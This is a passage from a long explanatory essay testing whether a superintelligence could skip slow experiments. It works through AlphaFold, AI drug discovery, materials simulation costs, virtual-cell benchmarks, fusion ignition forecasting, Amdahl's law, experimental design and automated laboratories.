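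In drug research, AlphaFold's clearest gains have come in the early stages. In 2023 the company Insilico Medicine and its academic partners described a search for a molecule that binds CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer whose structure nobody had measured. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction, they found a weak binder within 30 days and made only seven compounds to do it. A second round, based on the results of the first, produced one that bound about sixteen times more strongly. The prediction removed the wait for a crystal structure, but the chemists still had to make and test the first round of compounds before they could design the second.

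Isomorphic Labs is a larger test. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spun it out of DeepMind in 2021 under Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Hassabis first aimed to start clinical trials of AI-designed drugs by the end of 2025. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) reported in May that the company had delayed this to the end of 2026. By then, according to The Pharma Letter, several of its drug candidates were in the safety studies that regulators require before a first human trial.

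In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion in investment and positive laboratory results in cancer and immune disease, but said it was still driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, reported that this round and the one in May were the year's two largest biotechnology investments. Later that month, the Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* noted that the company had not yet tested a medicine in people.

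This doesn't show that its drugs are bad. Five years from the start of a project to the first trial is fairly normal in the industry, and Isomorphic also had to develop its software and hire staff. But it doesn't yet suggest a great acceleration, even with AlphaFold's makers in charge and plenty of money. The company has also sought more experimental data. Under an agreement that Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 19 November, it will use private data from the drugmaker MSD to design molecules against a cancer target, and MSD will do the preclinical and clinical work.

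A better structure also doesn't show which protein a drug should act on. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials are good keys for the wrong lock. Finding out whether blocking a protein will help patients takes trials that last for years, even when its shape is known to within an atom's width.

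### Which side AlphaFold supports

AlphaFold 2 is the best evidence against a broad reading of Kelly's second premise. Before 2020 the archive already contained enough information to predict most protein structures accurately, but thousands of specialists had failed to extract it. The archive may have contained enough much earlier. The OpenFold project, which rebuilt AlphaFold 2 with open code, found that training on 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training set, gave nearly the same accuracy early in training. The archive passed 10,000 structures around 1999. A superintelligence in that year might have needed other methods, because biologists had sequenced far fewer related proteins and computers were much slower. Still, the data probably allowed a solution before people found one.

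The same history supports Kelly's view that the information came from experiments. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, called AlphaFold an extraordinary achievement built on decades of experimental work. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* says that such programs would have been impossible without the archive. That may be too strong, since a good enough physicist with a good enough computer might calculate structures from the forces between atoms. But that approach had failed, and AlphaFold succeeded by starting from measured structures. CASP then needed more measured structures to show that AlphaFold worked.

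On either reading, the scenario's timetable is still too short. To build its device, the machine has to work in the other direction, from a desired shape and function to a sequence. Protein designers now do this too. On average, about 46 percent of the proteins designed with BindCraft, a method published in 2025 that runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse, attached to their chosen target in laboratory tests. If a device needed twelve new proteins and each worked independently with that probability, the chance that all twelve worked would be 0.46^12, or about one in 11,000. An AI could order ten versions of each protein and would very probably get at least one working version of all twelve. But somebody would have to test them to find out which ones worked, and the scenario leaves no time for that. A superintelligence would presumably have a much higher success rate, but it would need a rate of about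 94 percent on each protein to get all twelve right even half the time.

For other problems, the important question is whether a similar archive exists. Protein structures had unusual advantages. Researchers have recorded them in a common format since the 1970s, as *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* explains, and journals and funders eventually required authors to deposit them. According to *Structural biology data archiving*, storing a structure permanently costs only about 1 percent as much as determining it. Each record pairs a clear question, the protein's sequence, with a clear answer, the positions of its atoms. Evolution also produced billions of related sequences, which give further clues to the structures.

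Like AlphaFold, DeepMind's weather model GraphCast learned from existing data. In 2023 it was trained on 39 years of global weather records, which European forecasters had already combined into a consistent grid. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on about 90 percent of the measures in its test. This required no experiments on the atmosphere, but new weather data arrives every day, and the records contain no example of, say, a climate five degrees warmer.

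Genetics has plenty of data but lacks many of the answers. GenBank, the public archive of genetic sequences, holds billions of records, but a sequence alone is not enough to tell what a gene does in a living body. Medicine has millions of patient records, but hospitals keep them in different formats, and they seldom show why a patient got one treatment instead of another.

Aging research has no archive comparable to the Protein Data Bank. The equivalent would be a hundred thousand treatments, each paired with a reliable measurement of how it changed the length of human lives. DrugAge, a public database, lists more than a thousand compounds that researchers have tested for effects on lifespan, but mostly in worms, flies and other short-lived animals. A clever reader may find a good candidate drug in it. But AlphaFold's success gives little reason to expect that the reader could also predict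 how long people taking the drug would live, because nobody has yet collected the human data needed to learn to make such predictions.

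## Whether simulation can replace experiments

If nobody has collected the data, a machine might try to generate it by simulating the experiments. Simulated mice could live and die in seconds, so a researcher would not have to wait years to see whether a treatment for aging worked. Kelly anticipated this reply in his 2008 essay on The Technium. He agreed that people would one day simulate a cell much faster than real time, but wrote that "the testing, vetting and proving of those models" would still take calendar time.

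A simulation starts from a description of a system and applies rules to calculate what the system does next. Sometimes nobody knows the rules. No simulation could have shown whether the Higgs boson exists, because the particle would appear only if the programmer had put it into the equations. Scientists may also know the rules exactly but lack the computing power to apply them. Finally, they need to know the system's starting state. Even a perfect theory of silicon cannot predict the properties of a particular lump unless someone has measured its temperature, pressure and impurities. Greater intelligence helps most when computing power is short, because a cleverer mathematician may find a shortcut. It can also suggest unknown rules, but it cannot confirm them or take measurements.

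### The band-gap calculation

titotal, the computational physicist who disputed Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, gave an example of the cost obstacle in another 2023 essay. Electrons in a solid can have only certain energies. In a semiconductor, a gap separates the energies they normally occupy from the next ones available, and the width of this band gap determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asked how long a computer would need to calculate the gap of any given crystal to within 1 percent.

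Physicists have known the relevant law, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926. The trouble is that every electron repels every other, so the equation has to describe all of them together. If a programmer divides space into K points along each of its three dimensions, the state of N electrons takes

K^(3N) numbers.

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. Storing their quantum state before any calculation, with only ten points in each dimension for each electron, would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

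Physicists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes only K^3 numbers. But nobody knows the exact form of one term in it, which covers part of the electrons' effect on each other. The simplest substitute, called LDA, treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to an even soup, and it often makes band gaps too small by a factor of two or more. A method called GW describes the interactions much better but costs more. The cost of LDA grows as the third power of the number of electrons, and that of GW as the fourth, so ten times as many electrons take 1,000 times as long with LDA and 10,000 times as long with GW. titotal illustrated this with a computer that needs one minute for the smallest LDA calculation:

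| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Even GW is not accurate to within 1 percent. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, its most careful version was off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. titotal concluded that nobody can currently do the calculation to the required accuracy for every material, and that a superintelligence would face the same mathematical limits.

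That is true, but nobody knows where those limits lie. The table describes the standard forms of the two methods, and Georg Kresse's group in Vienna had already published a faster form of GW in 2016. Its computing time grows only as the third power of the number of electrons. If it also took 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take 69 days for 1,000 instead of two years. Some of titotal's readers pointed out that AlphaFold had found a shortcut where direct calculation looked hopeless. titotal answered that success with one problem is little evidence of how hard a different one is, and doubted that machine learning would find a shortcut for band gaps, but didn't rule it out.

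By 2025 machine learning had improved the speed of simulations more than their accuracy. That May, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a dataset of more than 100 million DFT calculations that had taken about six billion processor-hours. Berkeley said that networks trained on such data can match DFT about 10,000 times faster, but they also learn DFT's errors. On Matbench, a public test of programs that predict the properties of materials, the best models missed DFT's band gaps by an average of about 0.16 electronvolts, equivalent to 14 percent of silicon's gap. The DFT values used as targets are usually too low themselves.

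Microsoft's Skala network, also from 2025, aims to improve the accuracy as well by supplying the unknown term in DFT. The developers trained it on results for small molecules from methods that need far more computing power, and reported that it predicts the energy needed to pull such molecules apart about as accurately as chemists can measure it. Most of the training data came from computers, so better calculation can produce new and reliable knowledge where the laws are known. But small molecules are the easiest case, and the developers still needed measurements to know that the calculations used for training were right.

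### Virtual cells

All three obstacles affect the simulation of a cell. A human cell has about 100 trillion atoms, far too many to simulate by solving the Schrödinger equation. Biologists model genes and proteins instead, but they do not know all the rules for how these interact. Two cells in the same dish also never start in quite the same state.

Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has gone furthest with a model built from known reactions. The model simulates a bacterium that other researchers had stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. The living cell divides in about 105 minutes, but the group's 2025 simulation of one division took days to run. This fits Kelly's 2017 remark that a very detailed simulation runs slower than its subject, although faster computers could change that.

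Most "virtual cells" are neural networks trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells. A user chooses a gene to switch off or turn up, and the network predicts how the activity of the other genes will change. If the predictions were reliable, a biologist could skip the experiment.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such networks. They used published experiments in which other biologists had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The networks learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The competition was a formula that uses no data on pairs at all:

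activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells

The activity values are logarithms. If a gene's activity is 3 in untreated cells, 4 with A turned up and 5 with B turned up, the formula adds the increases of 1 and 2 to the original 3 and predicts 6 with both turned up. Every network had a substantially larger error than this formula.

Adding up two genes' separate effects fails by definition when the genes together do something surprising, and those cases are the main reason to run the experiment. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such cases among 124,000 possible ones. None of the networks found them better than a rule that assumes the pair changes nothing. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

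In another test, the networks had to predict the effect of altering a gene that nobody had altered in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average effect of the alterations in that data. The only approach that consistently beat the others was a linear model first trained on a separate set of experiments in which biologists altered genes. Training on data from millions of unaltered cells added little. Such data shows which genes tend to be active together, but it is hard to tell from it which genes control which.

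The study used only four datasets and ran the networks mostly with their standard settings, though the networks' developers were asked to check the code. Other comparisons had similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also beat the leading networks with a simple method. In *Systema*, which covers ten datasets from five types of cell, plain averages did about as well as the networks. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extends the result to an easier-sounding task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a treatment when its effect on other groups is already known.

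Developers have also reported better results. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a network that learns from many altered-cell experiments at once. Its developers say it predicts unseen experiments better than several of the older networks. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, said in 2025 that its State model was the first to beat simple baselines consistently. It had trained State partly on data from more than 100 million altered or treated cells. Both networks therefore relied on a large supply of experiments. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that the networks do better on some newer measures of success and describes the question as still open.

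Arc also started a yearly contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge, in June 2025. Its biologists reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human stem cells. They gave entrants the results for half the genes as training data and kept the results for 100 others for the final test. Some entrants found they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions, without describing the cells any better. A high place in the contest is therefore weak evidence that a network could replace the laboratory. Arc also still had to experiment on all 300 genes to run the contest.

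Even a network that won fairly would predict only the gene activity in a dish of cells soon after a change. Kelly asked about aging, which takes decades and involves the whole body.

### The forecast of fusion ignition

Researchers have made a successful forecast in fusion, Kelly's other example. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a tiny capsule of heavy hydrogen until its nuclei fuse. Ignition means the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

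The facility's managers had expected to succeed much earlier. According to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, their confidence came from simulations with more than a million lines of code, which drew on well-tested theory and measurements from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions. The ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without success. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reports that the best shots fell short of ignition by a factor of 3 to 10, and that the fuel reached only half the necessary compression.

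Reviewers for the Department of Energy said that year that the failure revealed a "significant lack of fidelity" in the codes. They worried the codes were of limited use even for choosing the next experiments. Christopher Deeney, an official at the agency that funds the facility, admitted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* that the campaign's schedule had depended on the codes being a good guide.

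This was close to the test Kelly had in mind. Experts had half a century of data and the fastest computers in the world, and they still could not work out a successful design without more shots, though they might have worked out more than they did. Daniel Clark and colleagues later studied a shot from March 2012. When they simulated it without any flaws, it produced nearly eighty times as many neutrons as the real shot. When they added uneven X-rays, a rough capsule surface and the thin plastic film that held the capsule in place, and ran the simulation in three dimensions, the neutron count came within a factor of about 1.4 of the measurement. Much of the error had come from the starting conditions, and the designers already knew the film was there. A better modeller might have taken its effect seriously sooner, but the group knew which flaws to look for because the shots had failed.

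In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy, about 70 percent of what the lasers had put in. The laboratory then fired the same design several more times, and the yields varied a great deal, because small flaws in the capsule or the laser pulse could spoil a shot. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, explain how they turned those disappointing repeats into a forecast:

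1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule with different flaws and trained a neural network to imitate the results. They needed the fast network because the next step takes about a million runs.
2. For each real shot, they used Bayes's rule to find the flaws that would best explain the measurements.
3. They combined the shots to estimate how much the flaws vary when the design stays the same.
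4. They ran a few dozen simulations of a new design, adjusted the network to fit it, and calculated how the design would perform with the same range of flaws.

The new design had a slightly thicker capsule and a laser pulse of 2.05 megajoules instead of 1.9. Kustowski and colleagues gave it a 48 percent chance of ignition, compared with 7 percent for the old design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which runs the facility, gives the figures as 50.2 and 17.3 percent and says the team showed its forecast to senior managers a few days before the shot. On 5 December 2022 the capsule released 3.15 megajoules. The team had predicted two to three times the 2021 yield if the shot ignited, and the actual yield was 2.3 times as high.

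*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure in its abstract, putting the probability before the experiment at more than 70 percent. But Kelli Humbird, one of its co-authors, said in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70, so the forecast the managers saw was about 50 percent.

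One success cannot prove that a forecast of roughly even odds was right, but it is evidence against the view that the new design was no better than the old one. By Bayes's rule, the ignition shifted the odds in the forecasters' favour by a factor of 48/7, or about 7, using the figures from their slides, and by a factor of about 3 using the laboratory's. Humbird told LLNL that one good prediction does not validate a model. The team went on to forecast later shots. Kustowski and colleagues described these as the beginning of a validation set and reported that the results agreed with the forecasts.

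The forecast's most important input, the range of flaws, came from earlier shots, because simulations could calculate what a given flaw would do to a capsule but not how often it occurred. Ignition came a decade later than the codes had first predicted, and it is still far from the "working nuclear fusion" Kelly wrote about, because a power plant would have to ignite capsules several times a second.

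### When a tested model saves experiments

Once a model has passed its tests, people can use it repeatedly in place of some experiments. titotal described how physicists search for materials this way. They run a rough simulation of thousands of candidates, discard 90 percent, run a slower and better simulation of the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory. The model does not need to be very accurate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates are good, and a model correctly picks out 8 of them but also wrongly accepts a tenth of the others. The laboratory then tests about 1,000 candidates instead of 10,000, but misses two good ones.

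A model can also save calendar time where experiments are scarce and each depends on the last. The fusion facility fires only about ten full-scale shots with heavy hydrogen a year. Kustowski and colleagues compared three further designs on a computer and estimated their chances of ignition at 74, 83 and 93 percent. If those figures are even roughly right, the laboratory can try the best design first and may save months.

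A model is most reliable when it interpolates, meaning that it predicts cases that lie between those its makers have measured. A small example shows why. Suppose an experimenter has measured a quantity y at x = 0, 1 and 2, and found 0, 1 and 2. Two formulas fit perfectly:

y = x

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

At x = 1.5 the first formula predicts 1.5 and the second 1.125, so an engineer who picks the wrong one makes a modest error. At x = 5 they predict 5 and 65. More careful tests between 0 and 2 would soon show which of these two is wrong, but real models have many more terms, and some matter only outside the tested range. The fusion codes had been developed over years of experiments at lower energy, and they failed when the laser became more powerful. It is reasonable to assume a smooth formula between measurements, but predictions about new conditions have to be checked by experiment.

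Kelly wrote that checking a simulation has to "match the rate" of the thing simulated. That is too strict, because scientists can also test a model on old results that its makers did not use. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested seven networks this way without growing any cells. Scientists have to wait only when nobody has recorded the results they need for the test.

Some of the data needed to test a simulation of human aging already exists. Health records cover many people's lives from middle age to death, and a computer could check in an afternoon how well the simulation predicts them. But taking a new drug for thirty years would put the body in a condition those records don't cover, so they can't be used to check whether the simulation is still accurate. Doctors would have to give people the drug and wait, unless some earlier measurement could reliably predict the final result.

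## Ways to need less experimental time

An early measurement that predicts the final result makes each experiment shorter, but it leaves the number of experiments unchanged. Kelly wrote about experiments in general, and the word covers four quantities that can vary separately:

- how many experiments there are
- how long each one lasts
- how many run at once
- how many have to follow one another

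A more intelligent planner can reduce the number of experiments by choosing ones that reveal more. She can sometimes also shorten the chain of experiments that must run in sequence, by guessing well or preparing for several results in advance. She has less power over how long each experiment takes, though she may find an earlier sign of the outcome or a faster system to study. How many experiments run at once depends mostly on money, space and equipment. Anissimov's list of ways to accelerate research covers the other three quantities but does not treat the chain separately.

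If a round is a set of experiments that run side by side, then

waiting time = number of rounds × duration of a round

A laboratory with room for 20 mouse studies at a time needs five rounds to complete 100 of them, or fifteen years if each study takes three. With room for all 100 at once, it needs three years. But if four of the studies must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before, the work takes twelve years even with room for all 100.

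### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made a similar argument about computers with many processors. About 40 percent of instructions were housekeeping, such as managing data, and seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve this share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Extra processors could therefore make a computer at most five to seven times faster.

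His paper contains no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual one. If a share s of a project's time cannot be shortened and the rest goes N times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

However large N becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/s. Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six of waiting for experiments, so that s is 0.6:

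| Change | Thinking | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 0.4 years | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.6 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7 |
| Instant thinking, half the serial steps | 0 | 3 years | 3 years | 3.3 |

Increasing thinking speed from ten times human speed to infinite speed saves less than five months, while halving the serial steps saves three years. In a real laboratory, people also think while they wait, so faster thinking might save even less than the table shows.

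Amdahl's law supports Kelly's fourth premise only if the amount of waiting is fixed. If a cleverer planner could do the same project with a tenth of the serial steps, the project would take about seven months, which the formula allows. Amdahl noted that computer designers had overcome one bottleneck after another.

Gustafson objected that people seldom use a faster machine to do the same job sooner. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on a computer with 1,024 processors. The serial share of these programs was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, so for jobs of fixed size, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 200 at best. The group gave the machine larger problems instead, and because the serial part hardly grew with them, the reported speed-ups were 1,016 to 1,021.

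A laboratory with a thousand times more equipment could test a thousand times more drugs in the same three years. This is a good reason to expect much more science from a superintelligence, but it helps Kurzweil less, because he needs one particular result by a certain date. A fast thinker could also use its extra thought to plan each experiment, which might produce that result sooner.

### Serial and parallel tests

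Suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds and knows that exactly one kills a certain bacterium. She can mix compounds in a dish without spoiling them. If she tests half of them in one dish, she learns which half contains the effective compound. By halving the remainder each time, she finds it in ten tests, but she can't start each test until the previous one finishes. She could instead test every compound on the same day, each in its own dish.

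| Plan | Tests | Rounds | If a test takes a day | If a test takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the candidates each time | 10 | 10 | 10 days | 30 years |
| Test 32 groups of 32, then the 32 in the winning group | 64 | 2 | 2 days | 6 years |
| Test every candidate at once | 1,024 | 1 | 1 day | 3 years |

The plan with the fewest experiments is therefore the slowest. The chemist may not mind the delay when tests are quick and cheap. *Efficient discovery of responses of proteins to compounds using active learning*, a study of how to choose drug tests, similarly recommends large batches when each batch is costly to set up, and small ones when set-up is cheap and results come quickly.

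Clever design can sometimes save both tests and rounds. To find which one of eight compounds, numbered 0 to 7, kills the bacteria, the chemist needs only three dishes. She puts compounds 4, 5, 6 and 7 in dish A, 2, 3, 6 and 7 in dish B, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 in dish C. If the bacteria die in A and C but survive in B, the answer is compound 5, the only one in A and C but not B. The same method finds one compound among 1,024 with ten dishes in a single round. That saves nine rounds compared with halving the candidates one dish at a time, or more than a thousand dishes compared with testing each compound separately.

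But the method depends on exactly one compound killing the bacteria. If compounds 1 and 6 both work, the bacteria die in all three dishes and the chemist wrongly picks number 7. The method also works much less well on animals, since a mouse given 512 drugs at once would probably die from the mixture.

Money can also reduce the time a chain of tests takes if the planner can foresee the possible results. Suppose each test in a chain of ten has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next test. Then 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests might be needed. A rich laboratory could run them all at once and ignore the irrelevant ones. A superintelligence might foresee more of the possible results and leave out tests for the unlikely ones. The plan fails if a test gives a result nobody expected, or if a later test needs a material that only an earlier one can produce.

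### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian experimental design is a mathematical method for choosing experiments. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces it to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed choosing the experiment with the most expected information. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe how to use it repeatedly:

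1. List the possible answers to the question and give each a probability.
2. For each experiment under consideration, work out how probable every result would be under each answer.
3. Calculate how much the experiment should reduce the uncertainty on average.
4. Run the best one, update the probabilities by Bayes's rule, and start again.

The calculation in step 3 is

expected information = uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty that would remain if the answer were known

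Testing half of the chemist's 1,024 compounds together in one dish is expected to give one bit of information. Testing a single compound is expected to give only about 0.011 bits, because the result will almost certainly be negative. A coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, but knowing which compound works would not reduce it, so the toss is expected to give 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the compounds.

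For realistic experiments the calculation takes a lot of computing, because it requires an average inside another average. With a standard method, reducing the mean squared error a hundredfold usually takes at least a thousand times as much computing. A faster thinker has a direct advantage here. But Rainforth and colleagues also warn that the calculation is only as good as the model that predicts the results. If the true answer isn't among the possibilities the model includes, the calculation may favour the wrong experiments, and a rule of thumb can work better.

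Active learning is the use of such methods by a machine-learning program that selects its own data. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies of programs that choose experiments, mostly in materials science. To measure the saving, they used

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needed / experiments the program needed

to reach the same target. The median was 6, and the values ranged from 1.3 to 100. The largest came from a search for better ways to make thin metal films, in which 100 chosen tests did as well as 10,000 random ones. That equals the saving Anissimov had imagined, but it came from a simulation built on laboratory data.

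The studies usually compared their programs with random choice, which is a poor stand-in for a scientist. Most also replayed tables of old results instead of running new experiments. When the programs competed with people, the gains were smaller or slower to appear. In a simple simulated search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the program needed ten. In another comparison, 50 expert chemists and a program looked for the best conditions for a reaction. The chemists had 15 percent higher yields over the first five experiments, but the program overtook them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists found.

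Adesiji and colleagues found that programs tended to save more experiments when there were more variables to adjust, such as temperature, time and the amount of each ingredient. Biology has many variables, so this favours Kelly's critics. But in the review's simulations, random measurement errors greatly increased the number of experiments the program needed when the best conditions occupied only a small part of the search space.

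Running one-sixth as many experiments doesn't always save time. Suppose a program that uses earlier results to choose each test needs 100 tests to do as well as 600 random ones, and each test takes a day. With one test bench, the program finishes in 100 days and the random search in 600. With 600 benches, the random search finishes in one day, but the program still takes 100 if it waits for every result. Programs can avoid most of this delay by choosing tests in batches, but they then have fewer results to guide each choice.

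### Sixteen days instead of 560

A battery experiment shows how the different ways of saving time combine. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Attia, Grover and colleagues compared 224 ways of charging a lithium-ion battery in ten minutes to find the one that let the battery survive the most charges. Running a battery until it wears out takes about 40 days, and their equipment could test 48 at a time. Testing each method three times would have taken 672 tests in 14 rounds, or about 560 days.

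The group used two shortcuts. A formula predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges, so a test took four days instead of 40. After each round, a program chose the next 48 tests, favouring methods that looked good or whose performance was still uncertain. The group never tested 117 of the methods. It had its answer after four rounds, or 16 days.

The total speed-up was 35-fold. Stopping the tests early made each round ten times shorter. Making better choices and not testing everything three times reduced the number of rounds from 14 to 4, a factor of only 3.5.

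But the prediction formula came from data on 41 batteries that people had already run until they wore out. To check the results, the group ran another 45 until they wore out, five for each of nine charging methods. The formula had tended to overestimate lifetimes, probably because the batteries had aged in storage, but it had ranked the methods fairly well. Batteries charged with the group's three best methods lasted 895 charges on average, compared with 728 for methods based on earlier research. If the group had started without the data from the 41 old batteries, the project would have taken roughly 40 + 16 + 40 = 96 days. That is still almost six times faster than 560 days, but more than 80 percent of the time would have been spent waiting for batteries to wear out.

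### High-throughput screening

A high-throughput screen uses robots to test many compounds on one biological target, such as an enzyme or a type of cell. The machine Anissimov cites in *Think Twice* handles 1,536 samples of 23 nanolitres each in one run, a total of about 35 microlitres, which is less than a typical drop of water. Testing a million compounds at one dose each would take 652 runs and 23 millilitres of liquid, or about five teaspoons. The fastest screening laboratories can run more than 100,000 tests a day, so they could test a million compounds in about ten days.

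Screening also works well with active learning. Testing every compound on every target soon becomes impractical, because each new target requires another full screen. *Active machine learning-driven experimentation to determine compound effects on protein patterns* describes a program that controlled laboratory robots and a microscope. It learned how 48 compounds affect the location of 48 proteins inside cells after running 29 percent of the possible experiments.

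Running more tests or choosing them better does not shorten the process under study. Human cells in a dish commonly take about a day to divide. A million dishes produce a million divisions in that day, but nobody can observe the tenth generation until about ten days have passed. Studies of lifespan in mice and people have the same limit. A chemist can often heat a reaction to speed it up, but the heat may also change what the reaction produces.

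Running more tests doesn't necessarily make drug development more productive. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge technical progress. Drugs had also become more likely to fail in clinical development than in the 1970s. The paper calculates that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts the effect on patients, a rise of 0.1 in the correlation, can matter as much as running ten times as many tests. Regulation and other changes could also have raised costs, so the history doesn't show that screening was useless. But a superintelligence would probably gain more from improving a test than from adding robots to run more tests.

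### Short-lived animals and cultured tissue

Researchers can avoid a slow process by studying a faster one. Biologists who work on aging have long used yeast, flies and the roundworm *C. elegans*, which lives about three weeks. According to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, two groups of researchers began screening worm genes on a large scale in the early 2000s. They fed the worms bacteria from collections of more than 10,000 strains, each of which switched off one worm gene, and looked for worms that lived longer. Over the next decade, these and other groups found dozens of genes that affect lifespan.

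Using short-lived animals can save a lot of time when experiments must run one after another. Ten rounds of lifespan studies take about 30 years in mice and 30 weeks in worms. Doing all ten in worms and then checking the final result in mice would take about 3.6 years. This is probably the best answer to Kelly's point about many generations of experiments, since most of them could be done in worms.

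Experiments on worms or cultured tissue can be faster, but their results are less relevant to people. Almost none of an adult worm's body cells divide, whereas many of a mouse's do, so a worm study can't show whether a treatment that keeps cells dividing, such as lengthening their telomeres, would cause cancer. Cultured human tissue avoids the difference between species, but it usually lacks a blood supply, hormones and most of the immune system, so it may not show how the treatment would affect a whole body.

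*Cross-Species and Human Inter-Tissue Network Analysis of Genes Implicated in Longevity* lists only four compounds in the DrugAge database that were reported to extend life in worms, flies and mice: metformin, N-acetylcysteine, rapamycin and vitamin E. The count gives a rough idea of how seldom results carry over between species, but it isn't a failure rate, because researchers had not tested every compound in all three animals and a published success may not hold up when others repeat it.

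Suppose one worm treatment in ten also works in mice, and each mouse test takes three years. Finding one that works by testing them one at a time would take 30 years on average. Testing ten at once would give a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of at least one success within three years, and testing thirty would raise it to 96 percent. These figures assume that the treatments succeed or fail independently. If all thirty rely on something that is true of worms but not of mice, they will all fail, and the researchers will have to start again after three years.

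## Laboratories run by AI

A round of experiments usually takes longer than the process under study, because someone has to decide what to test, prepare the samples, run the instruments and interpret the readings before the next round can start. In an AI-run laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry out most of them, so less time passes between rounds. The people who build these laboratories agree with Kelly that experiments are necessary but think each round can be much shorter.

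The work follows a loop:

1. Propose: software suggests a hypothesis or a recipe, using published knowledge and earlier results.
2. Plan: it turns the idea into exact instructions, such as the amount of each ingredient, the temperature and the time.
3. Execute: robot arms move samples between machines that mix, heat or incubate them.
4. Measure: instruments record what happened, and software converts the readings into a result.
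5. Update: the software revises its expectations in light of the result and chooses the next experiments.

People still choose the goal, build the equipment, buy and load the materials, repair breakdowns and decide whether to believe the results.

### The robot scientist Adam

An early example was Adam, an automated laboratory about the size of a small office cubicle. King, Rowland and colleagues used it to study yeast in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Biologists knew that enzymes must be speeding up certain chemical reactions in yeast, but in several cases they didn't know which gene encoded the enzyme. The group gave Adam a model of yeast metabolism that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals.

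For one of these enzymes, Adam's software found that biologists had already identified the gene in rats. It searched the yeast genome for similar genes and found three. The robots then retrieved frozen yeast strains, each lacking one of the three genes, and grew them with chemicals involved in the reaction. If a strain responded differently from normal yeast, the missing gene probably encoded the enzyme. The group later purified the three genes' proteins and confirmed by hand that each acts as the enzyme.

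Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve of the hypotheses had no earlier support and passed. Ross King, who led the project, and his colleagues found strong evidence for six others in papers missing from Adam's database, and they used these as a check on the method. King gave a slightly different count in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*: twelve new conclusions, seven already known and one apparently wrong.

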